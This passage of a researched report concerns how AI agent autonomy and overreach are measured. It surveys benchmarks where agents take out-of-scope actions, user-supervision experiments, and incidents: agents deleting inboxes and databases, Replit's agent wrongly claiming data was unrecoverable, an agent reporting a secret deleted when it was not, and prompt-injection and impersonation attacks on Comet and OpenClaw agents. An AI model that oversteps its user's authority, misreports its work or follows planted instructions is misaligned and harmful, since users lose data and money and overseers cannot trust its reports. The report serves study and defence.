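| 48 hours | 4 | 33% |

In this example, a user who wanted the "12-hour" agent to succeed four times out of five could rely on it only for tasks of up to 45 minutes.

The 12-hour figure is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated METR's task set and few of the tasks were very long. The human times are uncertain too. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.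 The rate at which horizons double was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation.

However, equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

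In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The tasks in the new suite are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

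In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. Starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a leading model released that November would have a horizon of about 29 hours at the slower rate or 57 hours at the faster one. Both figures are rough extrapolations and fall within the margin of error for Opus 4.6 itself. A long horizon also doesn't make a model reliable enough to work as an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for staff.

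A time horizon measures capability, not permitted autonomy. If a user switches Claude Code from auto mode to manual mode, the agent needs consent to run most commands, but the model's time horizon stays the same. METR also scores only whether the agent completed the task. An agent that repairs a program but deletes a colleague's backup in the process would pass a test that checks only the program.

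### Reading the code instead

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) instead grades an agent without running it. A reviewer reads the orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that directs the agent's work, and scores the agent on its potential impact and built-in human oversight. This is cheaper than testing the agent on long tasks, and the agent can't cause harm during the assessment.

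A reviewer reading the code might see that the software requires approval before every payment, which a time horizon would not show. But the reviewer can't tell from the code how often the agent succeeds or, where the developer leaves the decision to the model, whether it will ask for approval at the right moment. Outsiders also can't usually read the full code of a commercial product. Neither code review nor a time horizon establishes whether an agent that is free to act does only what its user wanted, which the tests of authorised scope examine.

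### Tasks built from real overreach

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions. For each case they wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions were out of scope. They then expanded these cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. An agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account.

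The test software did not block the out-of-scope actions, and an agent could finish every task without them. A simulated user answered questions but did not volunteer information. The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three scaffolds. Agents took an out-of-scope action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's scaffold.

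Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. Every test task was based on a case in which an agent had already gone too far, and ordinary errands probably offer fewer opportunities to do so. The count could also be too low for these tasks, since the researchers looked only for actions they had listed beforehand. The figures are more useful for comparing agents and conditions than for predicting how often a customer will have a problem.

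Those comparisons show that greater ability does not guarantee that an agent stays within its authority. Among the runs in which the agent completed its task, 19.1% included an out-of-scope action, almost the same as the overall rate. More reasoning also made little difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when the action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. They exceeded it more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a developer who tests only for prompt injection could miss the more common problem.

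Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, scaffold, reasoning effort and type of task. This fits the view that an L3 agent, which consults its user, is safer than an L4 agent, which rarely does. But the agents chose when to ask, so the same caution that led them to ask may also have kept them within scope.

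### Saying what is off limits

Several studies have tested whether agents behave better when the user spells out the limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of requests that differed only in a short passage stating what the user had consented to. A typical task was to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of important passwords. The table shows how often Claude Code did something unauthorised with each model in 76 such pairs.

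| Model in Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% comes from 76 scenarios with GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model, although the whole study included about 7,500 runs. With Anthropic's own model the rise was smaller but still clear. Qu and colleagues hand-picked these scenarios to represent different types of overreach, and treat the increases as an upper bound. When they also varied other features of the tasks, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. When they repeated the paired test with MiniMax-M2.7, the rate without the limits was 6.6% instead of 21.1%, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

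In the main set of 500 scenarios, the scaffold affected how often agents overstepped more than the model did. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source product that asks before continuing. Claude Code ran without its permission checks in this test, so the 27.7% does not describe its default behaviour.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found an even larger effect. They gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The tasks came from the same benchmark as the outside test of auto mode that found an 81% miss rate. Without a statement of scope, Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Alibaba's Qwen Code in 24. When the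 researchers added a sentence to each request specifying, for example, whose files the agent could delete and from which project, none of the three agents even proposed an out-of-scope action.

Most of the original errors were guesses about rules the agents had no way of knowing. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions they proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete old files linked to certain tickets and forgets to say "but only mine". An agent that deletes a colleague's files has made a serious mistake by not asking whose files to delete, but it hasn't ignored an instruction.

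In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured which kinds of vagueness cause this. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents, which mostly used small models, ran without approval prompts. In runs where they acted, they stayed within bounds 67.9% of the time when the target was named exactly, but only 8.6% of the time when it was vaguest. Vague wording about the action had less effect, because the agents could often work out what the user wanted once they knew the target.

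The agents were about as likely to go ahead when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). This result and the similar one from Zhang and colleagues are a concern for products at L4, where the user relies on the agent to stop before consequential actions. If agents don't become more cautious when a mistake could do more damage, developers have to build the pause into the scaffold.

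Scaffolds can also make it easier for an agent to ask clarifying questions. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked one in 31.8% of runs in Codex but in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, another scaffold. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking. The model also matters, since DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs in OpenCode.

### Automatic reviewers need the limits too

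Yang and colleagues also tested the three products' reviewing models. These approved 54% of Claude Code's out-of-scope actions, 80% of Qwen Code's and 93% of Codex's. They blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the models could distinguish authorised actions from out-of-scope ones. OpenAI, by contrast, had reported that its reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in the company's own artificial cases.

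Much of the gap arose because the requests left out rules defining the scope. When the researchers added those rules and resubmitted the recorded actions, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Stronger reviewing models did not make up for missing rules. In a repeat test with the original requests, Codex's usual reviewer approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and a stronger OpenAI model approved 82.

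Some errors remained even with complete rules. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one test it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium-risk. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Approving such actions may be reasonable for a tool meant to prevent disasters, but a user who said "only my files" would expect the reviewer to enforce the rule for small files too.

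### When the only route is forbidden

Clear limits did not produce the same obedience in *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026). Its 30 tasks imitate authorised security tests of websites, and the agent can reach its goal only by doing something the instructions forbid. In one task, the agent has to find a code in a restricted support ticket but may not change who owns the ticket. The right response is to try the permitted methods and then report failure.

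Across eight models, the estimated share of runs with a violation ranged from 13% to 66%. In 227 of the 1,440 runs with stated limits, the violation was certain because the agent produced the code, which it could only have done by crossing the boundary. A judging model flagged another 331 runs after reading the records of the agents' actions. In a blind check, a human expert agreed with 36 of 50 such verdicts and found no violations that the judge had missed. Correcting for the false alarms lowers the range to about 4% to 62%.

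In 46 of the runs, the agent obtained the code by forbidden means and then did not submit it. A test based only on the final answer would have counted these runs as obedient. Rewriting the limits as a formal list of rules made no consistent difference.

More capable models did not always violate limits more often. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81% of the tasks without limits and Sonnet 4.6 solved 71%, but when limits were set, Opus violated them in 30% of runs and Sonnet in 66%. Trinity Large Thinking had the lowest violation rate, 13%, but solved only 12% of the tasks without limits. Its low violation rate may be due more to limited ability than to restraint, and a more capable model in the same product could cross boundaries that Trinity never reached.

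### Why the rates differ

| Study | Did the user state the limits? | Was there a permitted way to finish? | Share of runs or tasks out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Often only by implication | Yes | 19.2% |
| Qu and colleagues, paired scenarios in Claude Code | No, then yes | Yes | 15.8% to 21.1%, then 0.0% to 3.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | No, then yes | Yes | 10% (Claude Code), 19% (Qwen Code) and 42% (Codex), then none |
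| Ji and colleagues | From exactly to very vaguely | Yes | 27.0% to 46.3% |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Yes | No | 13% to 66% |

The results range from no violations to as many as 66% because the tests differ in whether an agent can obey and still finish the task. In the tasks of Yang and colleagues, obeying a stated limit is part of doing the job correctly. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended exactly as intended rose from 25% to 94% once the limits were clear. In ScopeBench, an agent that obeys has to give up, which is probably much harder for it than choosing the right files because training rewards agents for completing tasks. Caldwell and colleagues accordingly describe their rates as an upper bound for situations where a permitted route exists.

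The researchers also counted different things. Caldwell and colleagues included forbidden attempts that failed, while Yang and colleagues' counts of 13, 54 and 24 tasks include only those in which something changed. Ji and colleagues highlight a range of 55.8% to 67.8%, but those are percentages of only the runs in which the agent acted. The table gives their rates for all runs, including those in which it stopped or asked. The models, tasks and scaffolds also differ, so the numbers can't be used to rank the products against each other.

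Researchers also disagree about how stating a limit affects a test. Qu and colleagues regard it as a flaw, because an agent may match its actions to the text instead of working out what the user would want. Yang and colleagues treat the same text as a remedy. Both views make sense. A user who can state the limits should do so, but a test with perfect instructions is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when its users write "clean up the old stuff".

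*SNARE* (2026) illustrates how much a headline rate depends on the search for difficult cases. It generates scenarios intended to provoke overeager behaviour, and agents took unauthorised actions in 19.51% of its harmless-looking tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported a similar rate of 19.2%, but the match is probably a coincidence, since different scenarios could have changed either number.

### How people supervise an agent

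An agent's mistakes matter less if its user catches them. In August 2026, Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions involving email, a calendar and an airport trip. Eleven were necessary for the user's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

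One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the user saw a prompt |
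|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action (34 people) | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review (44) | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Own rules (35) | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't clearly save time, since people also had to set them up. All three groups felt about equally in control.

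The rules did little because people chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases. They had reason to avoid "never", since the categories were much broader than the task. A "never" rule on spending would have stopped the airport ride the user had requested as well as the lounge pass. But choosing "ask" only postponed the decision, and when prompted, people approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group.

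It is less clear why this group was so much more permissive when asked. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything serious. Yan also assigned extra participants only to this group late in recruitment, so its members may have differed from the others. Approving an action outside the original request isn't always a mistake, either. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

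Narrower rules might work better, but they have to fit cases the user hasn't seen yet. Yan cites an evaluation of Janus, a permission assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. Simulated users in that evaluation found that a rule suited to one case could fail in a later one. Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. When Yan simulated "never" rules with a model that sorted tools by their consequences, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

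People in Yan's experiment were still much more careful than the professional testers in Anthropic's study of coding sessions, who refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, in plain language that included the recipient or the amount of money. More than a third of the proposed actions went too far, so the participants had good reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones, and they refused less often as they saw more prompts. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but both suggest that a prompt protects users best when it is rare, easy to understand and likely to matter.

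### From simulated tasks to live products

The rates in these tests depend on the mix of requests, which researchers choose. Ordinary users send a different mix, which nobody has published. Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of four kinds of request. Claude Code proposed something out of scope in none of the requests that named the exact target, in 38% of those that gave a range of tickets, and in about 19% overall. If a company's staff named the target nine times out of ten and gave a range otherwise, the same agent would overstep in about 4% of their requests.

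Most of these tests also remove safeguards that customers would have. Ji and colleagues turned off approval prompts, and Zhang and colleagues did not block out-of-scope actions, so that they could observe them. A customer's sandbox or approval settings might have stopped many of these actions. But live systems can be more dangerous than test systems, because they contain more data and other people may depend on what the agent changes.

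In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated user replied whenever the agent asked and never changed what it had authorised. A real user might be asleep, answer carelessly or agree to something because the agent made it sound necessary. The tests also gave each agent only five minutes, so they can't show whether an agent would still remember a limit after working for six hours.

Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Caldwell and colleagues asked for answers in a format common in hacking competitions. This could make an agent more careful because someone seems to be checking, or less careful because the task seems to be a game. The researchers could not tell which effect was stronger.

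Companies could look for overreach in records of real sessions, but Yang and colleagues found that users leave most of the relevant rules unstated. A company could tell from a log that an agent deleted a colleague's files, but not whether the user had meant the request to cover them. To measure how often live agents exceed their authority, the company would also have to ask users what they had meant to allow, preferably before they saw the result.

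## Incidents involving highly autonomous agents

Real incidents affect people's own email, data or money, unlike controlled tests, where researchers choose the tasks. The table covers four such incidents and one security flaw that researchers demonstrated. Its autonomy levels follow Feng and colleagues' definitions and reflect how each agent ran at the time, which was often not how the user had intended.

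| Case | Level in practice | What the user had permitted | Who could have stopped it | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | L4 | Building an app, then no changes during a freeze | The user, before the command ran | Separate live and test databases, better rollback, a planning-only mode |
| Perplexity's Comet, summer 2025 | L4 to L5 | Summarising a web page | The user, if they noticed in time | Repeated fixes, still incomplete after 20 August |
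| OpenClaw, February 2026 | L5 in effect, because messages did not stop it | Suggesting emails to delete, without acting | The user, but only at the computer | No reported change |
| Meta's Muse, September 2026 | L5 in effect, because the user did not know about the deal | Disputed | The user, if Muse had told him | Meta investigated; no reported change |
| An OpenAI dot, autumn 2026 | L4 | Arranging an office move by email | The user, at any time | No reported change |

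### A lost instruction and an off-switch out of reach

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had used OpenClaw on an unimportant test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to TechBriefly (2026). In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox too. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

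Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post and described her screenshots. In one message, while Yue asked what it was doing, the agent proposed to bin everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb".

The software most likely dropped her instruction when it condensed a long conversation to fit the model's limits. This explanation comes from a weak source, Samer's *Meta AI Safety Director's OpenClaw Agent Deletes Her Entire Inbox on Camera*, which links to a company that hosts OpenClaw and says the incident happened on a livestream, a detail the other accounts don't mention. But it would explain why the agent behaved well for weeks on a smaller inbox, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose a restriction given in conversation in the same way. The OECD's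 *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) instead describes the agent as ignoring her rule. Which account is right determines whether the model needs better training or the software around it needs fixing.

Yue had already asked for a low level of autonomy, so choosing a lower level would have helped only if the software enforced it. She had stated her restriction only in conversation, and the agent's access to her email account let it delete any message. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions even if the model had retained none of her instructions. An approval step built into the scaffold would also have prevented them, provided she read what she was approving.

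A stop button on her phone would have limited the damage but not prevented it. Feng and colleagues include an emergency off-switch even at L5, but hers was in another room. She may also have been able to recover the messages, because Gmail normally keeps deleted mail in the bin for 30 days.

### Too much access to live data

Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the app's database of business contacts. Lemkin had already called a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent ignored it. Both the app and the database ran on Replit, according to an interview with the company's chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

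The agent then told Lemkin he could not restore the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, he first relayed this claim and then reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced the three changes in the table. The most important one, separating the databases, doesn't change the agent's autonomy. An agent with access only to test data can work for hours without asking and still not touch a customer's records. The planning-only mode reduces autonomy to roughly L2 and would have protected Lemkin during the freeze. Asking him to approve every command would have been less reliable, since the professional testers in Anthropic's study approved many dangerous commands.

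Other coding agents have since made similar mistakes. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding program Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. In July, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026), Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data. The user's ability to step in matters a lot on the five-level scale, but it offers little protection here because nobody can reliably interrupt a nine-second mistake, so controls have to be in place before the command runs.

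### Hostile content in Comet

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet did not properly separate the user's request from the text of the page it was reading. They explain that an attacker could hide instructions in a page, or in a comment on someone else's site, and the agent might follow them using any account the user was logged in to. In their demonstration, a user who asked only for a summary of a discussion lost control of their Perplexity account. They reported no attacks on actual customers.

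Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. A second fix seemed to work on 13 August. After publishing the details on 20 August, Brave found that similar attacks were still possible and reported the problem again.

Chaikin and Sahib recommend that a browser agent always ask the user before a sensitive action, such as sending an email. This would probably have worked in their demonstration, because someone who had only asked for a summary would be surprised by a question about their email. They also want browsers to separate agent features from ordinary browsing, which would restrict the agent's tools rather than its autonomy. This would protect careless users too, because an agent that can only read the current page can't open an inbox, even if an attacker misleads it.

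Brave later disclosed flaws in browsers other than Perplexity's. Willison (2025) noted in October that Brave's report did not make clear whether the developers had fixed two of these flaws. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, by one of the Brave researchers, OpenAI adopted several of the Brave team's recommendations in its Atlas browser.

### Permission the user did not mean to give

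Meta released Muse in the United States on 22 September 2026. Within days, Muse had agreed to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace without the knowledge of its owner, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto. It settled on a price with the buyer and sent him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, Muse wrote "yep I'm here!", though Robb wasn't there. The buyer gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later, Muse sent an apology in Robb's name, saying he had been "tied up". Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report of the incident.

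Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to share it. Meta could argue that buyers need to know a pickup location. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that it remained unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Muse's later statement, "I never asked for consent", doesn't settle this, because a model can write a convincing confession without having any record of what the settings allowed. Replit's agent similarly gave a false account of the rollback.

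An approval request before Muse first gave out the address would have prevented the wasted trip, but the buyer still would not have known he was dealing with software. The autonomy scale covers only the user's control over an agent, and people on the other side of a transaction may have none.

Meta's own employees have also complained about Muse. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts about actions nobody had asked for, and fears that Muse was mixing up conversations from different accounts. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that Muse reminded one employee, on her personal phone, to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Requiring approval for purchases and outgoing messages would not prevent such intrusions, because Muse only read something and mentioned it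 to its own user.

The dot's user clearly gave it permission to act. A co-founder of the startup Plato asked it to arrange an office move, gave it access to his email and told it to complete the job. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026), relaying Business Insider, reports that the dot sent about 300 emails in a few days to movers, insurers and building managers. It announced every small change, asked whether nine o'clock meant Pacific time, and told some recipients unnecessary details about others. The movers complained that they couldn't keep up. After several days the co-founder still had no confirmed mover, and he found one without the dot.

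The dot had asked him questions several times, as an L3 agent would, and each time he told it to manage by itself. If he had answered, it would have operated with less autonomy. He now reads AI-written emails before sending them.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review checks each email's recipient and content against the user's instructions before a dot sends it. That check is badly suited to this failure, because almost any of the 300 emails would have looked harmless on its own. A daily limit on messages to the same person would have been more useful.

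### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts and command-line access, then invited 20 AI researchers to attack them for two weeks. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The study describes 11 cases in which the agents failed and five in which the attack did not work as planned.

Many of the failures involved people with no authority over the agent:

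- A researcher who invented an urgent deadline got one agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine.
- Another agent refused to give out a social security number, but forwarded the whole email that contained it.
- A researcher took the name of an agent's owner on Discord. The agent noticed in the existing channel, where it checked the account's permanent ID, but accepted the impostor in a new private one and deleted its own memory and settings files.

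In another case, a researcher asked an agent to delete a single email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for this, so it reset its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the provider's server. The agent had asked for confirmation first, but it asked the researcher, not the agent's owner. An approval request is useful only if it goes to someone with the right to answer it, and the scaffold could have ensured that it did.

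Shapira and colleagues rated the agents L2 on Mirsky's scale because the agents did not reliably recognise when to hand over to their owner. They concluded, however, that the agents were taking actions suited to L4, and they doubt that better scaffolds alone can close this gap.

The study shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, on software that was then at an early stage, but it was not designed to estimate how often agents fail. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so a less persistent group might have recorded that the agent resisted the attack. The agents also refused to forge an email's sender and resisted more than 14 versions of another attack.

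### What incident reports cannot show

A collection of failures by unattended agents can't show that such agents fail more often than supervised ones, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, which could be many or very few depending on how many agents were running. A smaller problem is that Cyera has an interest in the subject, since it sells security software for agents.

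Incident reports rarely include the total number of runs, but Anthropic disclosed one in July 2026. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which the model did so and hacked real companies (Fortune, 2026), or about one in 47,000 runs. These were cybersecurity tests, so the rate doesn't indicate how often a customer's coding agent deletes the wrong files. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a batch of records that the review had missed, SecurityWeek reports.

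Companies may also keep quiet about incidents. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how the public learned from Reuters, not OpenAI, that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki forum.

The cases that become public are often the most striking. Yue's case made her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, according to Fortune (2026), largely because her job is to keep AI under control. An accountant who lost 200 emails would probably have attracted little attention. Popular products also appear more often because they have more users. Muse had 3 million downloads within a week of its release. If one user in 100,000 had a serious problem each month, Muse would produce 30 cases a month, while an equally safe product with 10,000 users would produce about one every ten months.

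The facts of an incident can be uncertain. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the story comes from a Reddit post that its author later removed. In October, a Swedish season of the TV show The Challenge lost its finished edit. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites newspaper sources who blame an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor", and the programme director blames a failed backup. All three explanations could be right, since a person may have given the agent too much access and nobody had a working copy.

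Incident databases help with some of these problems. The AI Incident Database groups 12 reports about the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models under one incident number, so they aren't mistaken for 12 separate failures. It also records the date and the systems involved. The OECD's monitor gives reasons for classifying each case as an incident, in which harm occurred, or only a hazard. But its summary of Yue's case is AI-generated, so it needs to be checked against the original posts. To compare levels of autonomy, a database would also need each agent's permission settings at the time of the failure, and developers would have to publish how many sessions ran under the same settings without a failure.

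## Whether autonomy without matching evaluation raises the stakes of oversight

An agent that works alone for longer takes more actions before anyone looks at its work, and in that time a mistake can spread into later steps or become impossible to undo. If nobody has tested the agent, its user doesn't know how often it makes serious mistakes, so they can't judge how much checking is enough. Many users are in this position, since the AI Agent Index reports agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of its 13 most autonomous products.

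### The argument in numbers

As an example with invented figures, suppose an agent takes 100 actions to complete a task, and each has a 0.5% chance of being a serious error, regardless of what happened before. The chance that all 100 go right is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so about 39% of tasks contain at least one serious error. If a person reviews every action and catches 60% of the errors, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.2% per action, and about 18% of tasks still contain at least one uncaught error.

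Autonomy determines how many actions the agent takes between checks. If it stops for review after every ten actions, the chance of a serious error between reviews is about 5%. The chance is 39% if it stops after every 100 and over 99% if it stops after every 1,000. Frequent reviews let someone find errors sooner, though they don't reduce the number the agent makes. If an agent enters the wrong tax rate on its fifth invoice and keeps using it, a reviewer who checks after ten invoices finds six with the wrong rate, and one who checks after 100 finds 96.

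A late review may also find an error that nobody can repair. Suppose half of the serious errors are irreversible, such as payments to a fraudster, and the review happens after the task. The reviewer still catches 60% of the errors but can repair only half of those, or 30% of all errors. Lasting damage then remains in about 30% of tasks, instead of the 18% that would remain if every caught error could be repaired. A check before an irreversible action therefore prevents more lasting damage than an equally careful check afterwards.

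All these results depend on an error rate of 0.5%, but a user of an untested agent doesn't know its error rate. The table keeps the task at 100 actions and varies that rate.

| Serious errors per action | Tasks with at least one | Tasks with an uncaught one, if review catches 60% | Share review must catch to keep uncaught errors to 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 2% | None |
| 0.1% | 10% | 4% | 49% |
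| 0.5% | 39% | 18% | 90% |
| 2% | 87% | 55% | 97% |

A user who accepts problems in one task in 20 could let the first agent run unsupervised but probably shouldn't use the last one. A short trial won't reliably distinguish either from the agents in between. An agent with a 0.5% error rate has a 22% chance of completing three tasks without a serious error.

A longer evaluation could distinguish them. An evaluator who watched 6,000 actions, or 60 of these tasks, and found no serious error could say with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors was below 0.05% per action. This assumes that errors don't cluster in particular tasks and that the test resembles the customer's work. Many developers could afford a test this size, though it might be impractical for a rare or expensive task.

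The example leaves out how much harm each error does. A missing evaluation matters most for agents that can spend money, delete, send or publish. A developer's private tests may help it choose sensible defaults, but the customer still can't tell how much checking to do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, supports the main steps of this argument. According to the report, agents' failures can cause greater harm because people have fewer chances to intervene, and systematic tests of agents' reliability are limited and lack common standards. Bengio and colleagues add that some faults appear only in real use, so testing before release is not enough on its own.

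Bengio put the first point more strongly in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, saying that more autonomous AI "means less oversight". This is true of step-by-step supervision by the user, but not necessarily of oversight in general, because a second model, a spending limit or a daily audit can check an agent while its user is asleep. Someone also has to measure how well those checks work.

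### When many agents fail together

The calculation also assumed that one error doesn't make another more likely. This is doubtful when many products share a model, and almost all the products in the AI Agent Index rely on three model families.

Suppose 1,000 companies each run the 100-action task once a day, with a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. If their errors are independent, about 181 tasks a day end with an uncaught error, and the daily number usually falls between about 155 and 205. Now suppose they all use the same model. Its error rate is 0.1% on nine days out of ten, but a faulty update raises it to 4.1% on the tenth, so the average is still 0.5%. About 39 tasks end with an uncaught error on an ordinary day, and about 809 do on the day of the faulty update.

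Over the ten days the shared model causes fewer bad tasks, an average of 116 a day, because its errors are concentrated in tasks that have already gone wrong. This average is misleading because on the bad day some 800 companies need help at once, probably from the same few suppliers. If the reviewer is another copy of the model, and the update also cuts the reviewer's catch rate to 20%, the number of bad tasks rises to about 964.

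Bengio and colleagues say that agents built on the same base model, or using the same tools, may fail together in this way, but they found little evidence of it in deployed systems. The example therefore shows how bad such a failure could be but doesn't establish how likely it is. Developers can also limit the damage by releasing updates in stages. If the supplier sent the faulty update to ten companies first, about eight of them would have an uncaught error that day, and the other 990 companies could avoid the update if somebody noticed the problem in time.

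### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They examined how giving up more human control affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and security. Some benefits grow, such as the range of tasks an agent can help with, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

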